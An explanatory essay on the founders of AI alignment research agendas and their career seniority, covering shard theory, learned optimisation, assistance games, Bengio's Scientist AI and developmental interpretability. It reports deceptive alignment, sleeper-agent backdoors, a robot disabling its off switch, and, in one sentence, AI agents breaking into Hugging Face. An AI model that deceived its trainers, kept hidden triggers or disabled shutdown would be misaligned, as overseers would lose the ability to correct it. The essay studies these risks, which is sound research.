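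In early 2023 Turner and his colleagues studied a small network that moved a mouse through a maze to find cheese. They expected the network to have several goals that depended on context, and the mouse did seem drawn to both the cheese and the right-hand side of the maze. They recorded how the cheese changed the network's internal activity. When they subtracted that change while the network was running, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the right-hand side. They could also often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing a single number inside the network. These results fit shard theory, but two tendencies in a small network are weak evidence about the values of a much more capable system.

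The same trick worked on language models. Turner's team ran a model on a pair of contrasting words and used the difference to change its later output:

*new activity = old activity + strength × (activity for "Love" − activity for "Hate")*

The added difference is called a steering vector, a term other researchers had introduced in 2022. It requires only one pair of prompts and no further training. Turner's team used it to make models write more positive and less toxic text, and dozens of papers by others followed. By November 2023, Turner had become a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He and Mark Kurzeja tried to use steering there to raise Gemini's test scores, but failed.

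Pope instead worked with two MATS participants and an independent researcher on automatic ways to compare a language model's behaviour before and after further training. For example, if training had unexpectedly made a model write more favourably about geese, the method should reveal the change even if nobody had thought to test for it. Filan remarked that neither founder's project looked much like teaching an AI values the way a child learns them. Pope answered that standard training already resembled human learning closely enough. He said that the most useful work for someone who accepts shard theory is much the same as for other researchers who study today's models.

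This helps explain why the agenda faded as a separate programme while its founders and some of its methods did well. In October 2024 Turner still considered shard theory broadly correct, but wished he had called it a "frame" and stated its claims more precisely. He also found it less natural to apply to chatbots than to systems that act in the world. His MATS group kept the name Team Shard, but its summer 2025 project was about how training can lead models to hide their reasoning. At Google DeepMind that year he worked on teaching models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as the user's opinion or wording meant to get round a refusal. One version of this method trained the models' internal activity directly.

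Researchers still refer to shard theory occasionally. Most posts that link to Udell's overview date from 2022 and 2023, but later ones include a June 2025 post on changing the goals of a small trained agent and a March 2026 post on AI control. Steering has remained in use more than the theory has, and Anthropic used it in research on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested.

### Learned optimization

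*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. In AXRP (2021), Hubinger gave the example of a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. It would behave the same in training whether it had learned to head for the exit or for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, a network that had learned to head for the arrow would skilfully go to the wrong place. Getting a network to adopt the training objective is called "inner alignment", and choosing a training objective that matches what people want is called "outer alignment".

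The paper's most worrying case is "deceptive alignment". Suppose the network wants the green arrow but understands that its developers will modify it unless it reaches the exit. It could go to the exit throughout training, then go to the arrow once nobody can modify it. Good behaviour in training would then reveal little about what the network wanted. Hubinger and his coauthors did not think the AI systems of 2019 were dangerous in this way, and did not know whether later ones would be.

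The first four authors contributed equally, and the paper lists them alphabetically.

| Author | Position in June 2019 | Doctorate | Career age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | New graduate, starting an internship at OpenAI | None | 0 |
| Chris van Merwijk | | | |
| Vladimir Mikulik | | | |
| Joar Skalse | | Oxford, 2025 | |
| Scott Garrabrant | Researcher, MIRI | UCLA, 2015 | 4 |

Hubinger had finished his bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at Harvey Mudd College in May. According to his CV, he had the idea and organised the group while he was a summer intern at MIRI. The CV dates this to 2017 but also lists a Google internship in the same months, so the year is doubtful. Skalse was at least six years from his doctorate, which he received in 2025 according to his King's College London staff page. Garrabrant was the most experienced author whose career age is known,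 and he was also early in his career.

The group had unusually good support for such junior researchers. MIRI paid for the research and announced the paper on 7 June in *New paper* (2019). Hubinger and his colleagues thank Christiano, Leike, Drexler and eleven other people by name for comments on drafts. People around MIRI had already been discussing the underlying worry as "optimization daemons", a term that Hubinger and his co-authors hoped to replace because they found it misleading. Their main contribution was a set of definitions, with a glossary, that other researchers could use and dispute.

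Hubinger worked under Christiano at OpenAI that summer, became a research fellow at MIRI in November 2019, and was soon mentoring newcomers, including Mark Xu, who later co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge. He then moved to Anthropic, where he and his colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model trained to misbehave on a hidden signal could keep doing so after standard safety training. This made part of the 2019 argument testable, although the researchers had created the misbehaviour themselves.

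Shard theorists attacked the division of alignment into inner and outer problems, which had become common. Turner argued that it turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Pope doubted the argument for deceptive alignment. He imagined a person whose only aim is to increase the number of geese. By the logic of deceptive alignment, this person should seek the most rewarding experiences available, perhaps by taking a lot of cocaine, to stop the brain's reward system from changing that aim, even though this would do nothing for geese. The comparison is less convincing for an AI that earns reward by doing useful tasks, since doing them well would not make it less able to pursue another aim later.

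In the maze example, Hubinger described a network that learns one objective or the other. Turner's mouse seemed to have learned two, which suggests that the example left out a possibility.

### What the founders gained from being students

Hubinger's CV suggests that he had time for the project and a place to work on it. He began it during a summer internship and finished it around the end of his degree. Pope gave more weight to his knowledge of deep learning. He told AXRP that he had studied it a great deal, and that people who reasoned about AI without knowing how it worked had relied on misleading intuitions.

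Turner enjoyed directing his own research as a doctoral student, but he had to arrange that freedom himself. In 2018 he decided he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He found a new supervisor who would let him work on AI safety, whatever the consequences for his funding.

Turner felt that he had something to lose. He was insecure about his credentials, worried about criticism of his posts and deferred to better-known researchers. He also spent a lot of time learning mathematics to catch up with people like Yudkowsky and Christiano. Turner now thinks he stayed with his early problems too long, because proving theorems about a familiar subject was more comfortable than asking whether the work would solve alignment. He began to change his approach in spring 2022, near the end of his doctorate, partly because he had met Pope.

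## Agendas started by established professors

Some senior academics have started alignment agendas. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard university textbook on AI, was in his fifties when he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Yoshua Bengio was 61 and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, when he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI, in 2025. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, helped to launch developmental interpretability in 2023. But all three had made their names in other subjects and were fairly new to alignment, and two of the three agendas had a student or a newcomer among their founders.

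### Russell and assistance games

Russell was born in 1962, finished his doctorate at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty, so his career age in 2016 was about 30. In the late 1990s he helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's behaviour to work out what reward they seem to be pursuing, the reverse of finding behaviour that earns a given reward.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to have a robot watch people, infer what they want and do it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's only aim to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The harder flaw is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would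 alone. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot should be able to ask what a button does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot gains by finding out what the person wants, and the person gains by teaching it. Researchers now often call such games assistance games.

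In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and each staple 0.48, and the robot starts with no idea which she prefers.

| The person makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
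| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But the robot would learn from this only that she prefers paperclips, and it would overestimate by how much. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.04 but the robot becomes much more useful to her.

These games were hard to solve at any realistic scale because the computation required grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and the requirement that the person behave perfectly rationally.

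### The off-switch game

MIRI's researchers had tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried instead to give a robot a positive reason to leave the button alone. Their robot is designed to satisfy its owner's preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it treats the owner's decision to switch it off as evidence about them.

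Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a stack of papers. This is worth 10 to the owner if the papers are rubbish and −10 if they are not, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that they are. It has three options:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces its plan and waits, an owner who recognises the papers will stop it only when they matter. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

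The robot does best by waiting and has no reason to disable the switch. The result changes if the robot is more confident or the owner makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The robot that is 95% sure gains little by waiting for a perfect owner, and does better to ignore an owner who is wrong 20% of the time. With these values, it should wait unless the owner errs more than 5% of the time. The limit for the less confident robot is 40%.

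Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people err mostly on unimportant decisions, but found the same trade-off. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The trade-off is also the approach's main weakness as a safety measure. As a robot learns more about its owner, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer. If it is confident but mistaken, and knows that people make errors, it may disable the switch just when the owner needs it.

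Other researchers questioned the original game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, called those about the robot's beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied people with limited powers of reasoning and still found that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The central idea has therefore held up better than the original calculations, but it applies to a system that explicitly reasons about its owner's goals, and developers do not train language models to work that way.

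### Who launched Russell's agenda

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote both 2016 papers with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, who were all on the faculty. He is listed first on both and Russell last. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher, so the order suggests that Hadfield-Menell did much to turn Russell's concern into a formal problem.

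All four count as founders under the definition used here because they wrote the launching statement in June 2016. Russell still has a strong claim to the agenda, since he had worked on inverse reinforcement learning for almost two decades and his textbook already included a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward by dumping out dirt and cleaning it up again. But calling the agenda Russell's would leave out the student who is the paper's first author.

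Russell's seniority mattered more in setting up the centre, which opened that August. He recruited seven other principal investigators, including professors at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million for the centre over five years. In the same month it gave MIRI, which had worked on the problem for much longer, less than a tenth as much.

Russell had worked on alignment for about two years, counting from a 2014 article he co-wrote on superintelligent machines. This count leaves out his textbook's 2009 mention of Friendly AI, which was hardly a research contribution.

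### Why Bengio changed course

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 alarmed him, and according to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In 2023 he was the lead signatory of an open letter that called on companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months.

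Yoshua Bengio has explained more than once why he did not act on AI risk sooner. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that his results had seemed so far from human abilities that he had not considered how people might misuse them. He called this "wrong and short-sighted" and said he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems.

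Three years later, Bengio was harder on himself in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that motivated reasoning had led him to believe whatever let him continue the work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could not bear to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance.

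The two accounts are compatible, because a danger that seems remote is easy to dismiss. Bengio used the later one to urge employees of AI companies to reconsider their own reasons for staying. Neither account suggests that he lacked information. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he had been interested in the subject for about a decade. He had worked on alignment for about two years when he founded LawZero, but he had known of the arguments for much longer.

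### Scientist AI

Bengio traces the danger to agency, a system's tendency to pursue goals by acting on the world. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Training on human feedback, which Christiano helped to launch, can make this worse by rewarding answers for their effect on the people who judge them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that understands the world but has no goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the evidence gives 90% of the weight to theories on which a new chemical is harmless and 10% to theories on which it is certainly poisonous. A system that picked the best theory would call the chemical safe, while a Scientist AI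 would report a 10% chance of harm.

Scientists could use such a system to speed up their research, and AI developers could use it to help build more capable systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent is about to do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that compares the odds of harm if an output is released with the odds if it is withheld, and blocks the output if releasing it would raise the odds by more than a set limit. For example, if the chance of harm is 2% with the output and 0.1% without it, the output raises the odds about twentyfold.

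The predictor must be honest for any of this to work. Bengio and colleagues rely on two changes to training:

- **Contextualisation** separates facts from claims. The sentence "The earth is flat" enters the data as a record that a certain person said so at a certain time. Statements of fact are reserved for such things as measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.
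- **Consequence invariance** means that developers never adjust the system according to what its answers bring about. A forecaster whose pay depends on who wins an election has a reason to publish forecasts that sway voters. A forecaster whose only task is to explain a fixed set of records does not.

Contextualisation addresses much the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to say what is true rather than what a person would say. It also faces a similar difficulty, because phrasing a question as a matter of fact does not guarantee that the system will interpret it that way. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. Their 2026 paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished method.

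The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the guardrail and do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many related answers at once. If there were 20 such answers, and the predictor had an independent one in ten chance of making this error in each, the chance of it making the error in all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. A single flaw that affected all 20 would be far more likely, so the proof relies heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare and that training does not favour them. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm by people who misuse an honest system.

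In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his new research had raised his optimism "by a big margin". He later told 80,000 Hours that AI would be safe if developers could make it honest, and that there was a way to train a system to be honest. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice. They also argue that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies' models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. The mathematical work of 2026 is real progress, but it does not address the concern about timing.

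### LawZero's money and staff

LawZero opened in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. LawZero's donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A later Gates Foundation grant helped raise the total above $35 million.

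Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. It had not settled on a final product, but its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero in July.

The largest sum came in September, when Canada and Germany announced C$300 million (about US$216 million) in joint funding for LawZero. LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The amount is more than the combined total of all the grants that *A genealogy of AI safety* lists for the whole field from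 2014 to 2019.

Few other founders could have raised as much as Bengio, but his reputation was only one of the reasons. The announcement came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, when public alarm was high. Canada's AI minister also presented the funding as a way to strengthen the country's AI industry. A young founder with the same proposal in 2026 might have raised more than Russell did in 2016, though surely less than Bengio.

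Credit for the idea is also clearer than in Russell's case. The 2025 paper has 13 authors, but it identifies Bengio as lead author and lists the others alphabetically. LawZero says he conceived Scientist AI.

### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training, whereas researchers who study circuits usually examine a network after training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains that one motive is to learn how deeply a network has absorbed abilities such as deception, and so how well those abilities would resist later safety training.

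The mathematics comes from Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician who set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book. A model is singular if some of its parameters can change in certain ways without changing what it does. Most machine learning models, including neural networks, are singular.

The main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a trained network's parameters. In a model with two parameters, the settings whose error is within a small amount ε of the minimum cover an area that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

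| Error | Area for ε = 0.01 | Area for ε = 0.0001 | Area shrinks by | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 100 times | 1 |
| a² (b can be anything from −1 to 1) | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 times | ½ |

In the top row, both parameters have to be nearly right. In the bottom row, b makes no difference, so the model has two parameters but is effectively simpler. Real networks have too many parameters to measure such areas directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling settings close to the trained ones. They have to choose the distance carefully to avoid sampling from a neighbouring solution.

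A change in λ during training can show that the network has entered a new stage. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used such changes in 2024 to identify stages in the development of small transformers, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applied the same method to networks that learn to sort lists.

The theory is also relevant to Evan Hubinger's maze, in which a network could do equally well in training by learning to seek either the exit or the green arrow. According to *Patterning* (2026), Bayesian learning favours the simplest of several equally accurate solutions, as measured by λ. If this also holds in real training, researchers might be able to predict which goal a network will learn, or choose training data that favour the safer one.

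Murfet saw a use for Watanabe's theory in alignment, and in 2023 he and Hoogland proposed the agenda with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden. The four founded a research organisation, Timaeus, the same year. Watanabe did not launch the agenda, just as the neuroscientists who studied sparse images did not launch the sparse autoencoder agenda. Murfet brought the mathematical expertise. He also co-authored the 2024 study that Hoogland led and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), in which Edmund Lau and colleagues adapted Watanabe's global measure to the region around one trained network. The career-age entries for all four founders are blank, but Hoogland was new to the field and led the first major experiments.

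The agenda's best evidence still comes from small networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) addresses larger ones, where researchers have no independently known mechanism to check their results against. The paper compares a circuit to a machine's wiring diagram, and λ to how far the parts can move without changing what the machine does. Researchers can therefore tell from a change in λ that something has happened, but not what the network has learned.

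### Familiar tools in a new field

Russell, Bengio and Murfet all used mathematics that they or their fields had already developed, which helps to explain how they launched substantial agendas within a few years of taking up alignment. Turner, by contrast, had to learn much of his mathematics as a doctoral student.

Russell, Bengio and Watanabe also all base their theories on Bayesian probability, the standard account of how beliefs should change with evidence. Russell's robot revises its beliefs about a person as evidence arrives, Bengio's predictor estimates the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the data, and Watanabe's theorems describe learners that reason in this way. Companies instead train their models by making a long series of small adjustments that reduce errors or increase reward.

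Much of the doubt about these agendas concerns the gap between their mathematics and how people actually train networks. A robot defers to its owner if it has the right kind of uncertainty, but nobody knows how to ensure that a large language model has it. LawZero's proof assumes a lot about how training behaves, and researchers have not yet shown that singular learning theory can predict what the largest models will learn. Quintin Pope instead started from training practice, and had much less mathematics to support his conclusions.

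## The founders compared on four measures of seniority

Thirty-seven people launched the thirteen agendas in the case histories. Of the 18 whose career stage is known, 14 were early-career, Shane Legg and Geoffrey Irving were between early-career and established, and Russell and Bengio were established researchers. The large share of early-career founders may not mean that newcomers have an advantage, because the order of the founders by seniority changes a great deal from one measure to another. Most people who work on alignment are also fairly new to research, so one would expect most founders to be new to it too.

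### The founders in one table

All figures in the table describe the founder when the agenda was launched. "Unknown" means that the case histories give no date, though a record may still exist. Where there is good evidence of who had the idea, as with Bengio and Scientist AI, the table leaves out the other authors.

| Agenda and launch | Founder | Age | Career age | Time in alignment | Standing |
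|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 21 | Under 1 | 0 | Sole researcher at a new nonprofit |
| MIRI's mathematical agenda, 2015 | Nate Soares | About 25 | About 1 | About 1 | Researcher, MIRI |
| | Benya Fallenstein | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Researcher, MIRI |
| Assistance games, 2016 | Stuart Russell | 53 or 54 | About 30 | About 2 | Tenured professor, textbook author |
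| | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Doctoral student |
| | Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Berkeley faculty |
| Amplification, 2016 | Paul Christiano | Unknown | 0 | About 4 | Doctoral student |
| Human feedback, 2017 | Paul Christiano | Unknown | 0 | About 5 | Researcher, OpenAI |
| | Jan Leike | Unknown | About 1 | Unknown | Researcher, DeepMind |
| | Tom Brown | Unknown | 1 or 2 | Unknown | Unknown |
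| | Dario Amodei | Unknown | 6 | About 1 | Researcher, OpenAI |
| | Shane Legg | Unknown | 9 | Unknown | Co-founder, DeepMind |
| | Miljan Martic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Staff, DeepMind |
| Debate, 2018 | Geoffrey Irving | Unknown | 11 | Unknown | Researcher, OpenAI |
| | Paul Christiano | Unknown | 1 | About 6 | Researcher, OpenAI |
| | Dario Amodei | Unknown | 7 | About 2 | Researcher, OpenAI |
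| Learned optimization, 2019 | Evan Hubinger | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | New graduate, intern |
| | Joar Skalse | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Six years before his doctorate |
| | Scott Garrabrant | Unknown | 4 | About 3 | Researcher, MIRI |
| | Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Circuits, 2020 | Chris Olah | Twenties | About 7 | About 4 | Team leader, OpenAI |
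| | Five co-authors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Staff, OpenAI |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 | Paul Christiano | Unknown | 4 | About 9 | Director of a new nonprofit |
| | Ajeya Cotra | Unknown | About 5 | Unknown | Staff, Open Philanthropy |
| | Mark Xu | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Researcher, ARC |
| Shard theory, 2022 | Quintin Pope | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Doctoral student |
| | Alex Turner | Unknown | 0 | About 4 | Finishing a doctorate, then a postdoc |
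| Sparse autoencoders, 2022 | Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Beren Millidge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Staff, Conjecture |
| Developmental interpretability, 2023 | Daniel Murfet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | University mathematician |
| | Jesse Hoogland and two others | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scientist AI, 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | 61 | Over 30 | About 2 | Professor, Turing Award winner |

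Of the 18 founders whose career stage is known, 14 (78%) were early-career. The stage of another 19 is unknown. Three of these, Dragan, Abbeel and Murfet, had university posts, and if all three were established, the share would fall to 14 of 21, or two-thirds. Across all 37 founders, the early-career share could range from 38%, if none of the 19 was early-career, to 89%, if all of them were.

The cut-off matters less. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026), a study of how scientists at different career stages benefit from using AI, calls the first five years early-career, years 6 to 17 mid-career, and years 18 to 50 senior. With those limits, Olah and Amodei would move to the middle group and 12 of the 18 would still be early-career. The study also counts from a scientist's first publication, which often comes before the doctorate, so counting that way would probably move a few more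 founders into later groups.

### How the order changes

Nine founders have figures for both career age and time in alignment. The next table ranks them from most to least senior on each measure, using Christiano's figures for 2021 and Amodei's for 2017.

| Founder and launch | Rank by career age | Rank by time in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 | 1 | Joint 5 |
| Russell, 2016 | 2 | Joint 5 |
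| Olah, 2020 | 3 | Joint 2 |
| Amodei, 2017 | 4 | Joint 7 |
| Garrabrant, 2019 | Joint 5 | 4 |
| Christiano, 2021 | Joint 5 | 1 |
| Soares, 2015 | 7 | Joint 7 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 8 | 9 |
| Turner, 2022 | 9 | Joint 2 |

The founders' rankings by career age and by time in alignment are almost unrelated. The rank correlation is 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the orders match and about 0 means there is no connection. Only Olah is in the top three on both measures. Turner has the lowest career age of the nine but is joint second for time in alignment, because he switched to the subject early in his doctorate.

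Ranking the founders by age gives much the same order as ranking them by career age, at least for the few whose ages are public. Standing is harder to rank because it combines several things. Bengio and Russell clearly come first, and Legg probably comes next because he had co-founded one of the world's leading AI companies. Irving was an employee, although his career age was two years greater than Legg's. Standing can also change quickly, as Christiano's did between 2017 and 2021.

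### Christiano in 2021 and Russell in 2016

Christiano and Russell each launched an agenda and set up a research centre or organisation to pursue it. Russell was about 30 years past his doctorate and Christiano four, but Christiano had published on alignment for about nine years and Russell for about two.

Russell was clearly the more senior by the standards a university uses to appoint a professor. Christiano was better placed to say whether an alignment proposal was new, or why an earlier version had failed. Russell also had more job security, since he would have kept his chair if the new centre had failed, while Christiano's post depended on his organisation's ability to raise money.

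Open Philanthropy's grants followed the founders' professional standing more than their time in alignment. It recommended about $5.6 million over five years for Russell's centre and gave Christiano's Alignment Research Center $265,000 in March 2022, about a twentieth as much. This is only weak evidence, since Christiano's organisation had two research staff at the start of 2022 and may not have wanted more money.

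### The ceiling on time in alignment

The field's age sets a ceiling on any founder's time in alignment:

*ceiling = year of launch − year the field started*

The table's two starting years are 2000, when the Singularity Institute opened, and about 2014, when people could begin to make a living from alignment research.

| Launch | Ceiling from 2000 | Ceiling from 2014 | Longest known time among the founders | Share of the 2000 ceiling |
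|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI, 2001 | 1 | None | 0 (Yudkowsky) | 0% |
| MIRI's mathematical agenda, 2015 | 15 | 1 | 1 (Soares) | 7% |
| Assistance games, 2016 | 16 | 2 | 2 (Russell) | 13% |
| Human feedback, 2017 | 17 | 3 | 5 (Christiano) | 29% |
| Circuits, 2020 | 20 | 6 | 4 (Olah) | 20% |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 | 21 | 7 | 9 (Christiano) | 43% |
| Shard theory, 2022 | 22 | 8 | 4 (Turner) | 18% |
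| Scientist AI, 2025 | 25 | 11 | 2 (Bengio) | 8% |

In both 2017 and 2021, Christiano had more years in alignment than a 2014 start would allow, because he began as a student, before there were many jobs in the subject. The 2014 starting year therefore limits how long someone could have had an ordinary paid career in alignment, but not how long they could have thought and written about it.

Before about 2010, hardly anyone could be called senior in alignment. Suppose a researcher needs more than seven years in the subject to stop being a beginner, the same limit that ends the early-career stage. Yudkowsky reached that limit in 2008, seven years after he circulated his proposal. The Singularity Institute named its second researcher in June 2004, and if he began then, he could not have reached it before 2011. That leaves only Yudkowsky, and perhaps a handful of writers elsewhere, as senior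 by 2010.

Yudkowsky was new to alignment in 2001 because everyone was. The field's age explains much less about 2022, when Turner and Pope could in principle have had 22 years' experience. By then the main limit was that few people had started early. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* shows about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015. A reader who had been in the field at the time guessed that no more than 30 people were doing research on AI as an existential risk. The analyst agreed that 50 was too high, because it was calculated as if each organisation had had its present staff since its founding. If the reader was right and all 30 were still in the field in 2025, they would have made up about 5% of its technical researchers.

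### Why 14 out of 18 proves little

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, ten start an agenda, and eight of those ten are early-career. Whether early-career researchers are especially likely to start one depends on how many of the 100 are early-career. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Early-career researchers in the field | Early-career researchers who start an agenda | Others who start an agenda |
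|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| 80 of 100 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 90 of 100 | 8 of 90 (9%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

In the middle row, career stage makes no difference to a researcher's chance of starting an agenda. In the bottom row, early-career researchers start most of the agendas even though each is less than half as likely as a senior colleague to start one. For the real founders, the break-even point is 78%. If early-career people made up more than 78% of those who could have started an agenda, they were less likely than others to do so.

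Deciding who could have launched an alignment agenda is difficult. Russell and Bengio came to alignment from other parts of AI, so perhaps the comparison should include every computer science professor who might have done the same. There are thousands of them, and hardly any launched an agenda. Counting only people already in the field would make professors look far more likely to become founders.

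The case histories also leave out proposals that nobody adopted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 early-career researchers and 20 established ones each publish a proposal, and that other people adopt eight from the first group and two from the second. Early-career researchers would then account for 80% of the adopted proposals, even though only 4% of their proposals were adopted, compared with 10% of those from established researchers.

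Famous founders' careers are easier to trace. Amodei runs Anthropic, Olah co-founded it, and Christiano has held a senior government post, so interviewers have asked all three how they began. Martic and Mikulik helped launch agendas that were just as influential, but their rows are nearly empty. Fame also affects which agendas come to mind as important, since an agenda may seem major partly because its founder later became powerful.

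The count also depends on which founder represents a team. *Translating AI into scientific impact* represents each paper by its first author. By that rule, early-career researchers led nine of the eleven launches for which the first-named founder's stage is known. Counting the most senior known founder instead moves human feedback to the middle group and assistance games to the established group, leaving seven early-career launches. Neither rule is clearly better. Hadfield-Menell probably did most of the work on assistance games, but he did it with three Berkeley faculty members.

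The launches are not independent either. Christiano took part in four of the thirteen, and MIRI employed the founders or funded the research in three. If one funder had turned Yudkowsky down, or one student had chosen another subject, several of the launches might not have happened.

### How many people work on alignment, and how new they are

A fair comparison requires knowing the size and make-up of the whole field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 67 active technical organisations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and estimates that about 500 more people work in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles. Alignment agendas come mainly from the technical group. The analyst made an intuitive guess at each organisation's staff numbers based on its website, LinkedIn and its published research.

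The true number could be much higher. The new version raised the figures for earlier years because the analyst kept finding people who had already been in the field. One reader noticed this and estimated that the 2025 total might be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. Arb Research's estimates also suggest a larger field, with more than 500 people in iterative alignment and at least 100 in red-teaming (attacking AI models to find their weaknesses). The two sources' figures differ partly because of whom they include, since many AI company employees work on safety only some of the time.

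Growth gives a rough idea of how experienced these people are. The number of technical staff has risen by about 21% a year. If it had always grown at that rate and nobody had ever left, the share with *T* years or less in the field would be:

*share = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.21^T*

By this estimate, 74% of people in the field have worked on alignment for seven years or less. The real share is probably higher, because people leave and newcomers often replace them. Eight of the nine founders whose time in alignment is known had seven years or less. That is only one or two more than expected at 74%, so founders look about as new to alignment as everyone else.

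The formula implies that only 32% of people had been in the field for less than two years, but the figure was about 60% among respondents to the survey Berg and colleagues published in May 2024. Some of the gap may be due to people leaving the field, and some to who chose to respond. If the survey is more accurate, the founders tended to have more alignment experience than their colleagues, since six of the nine had at least two years.

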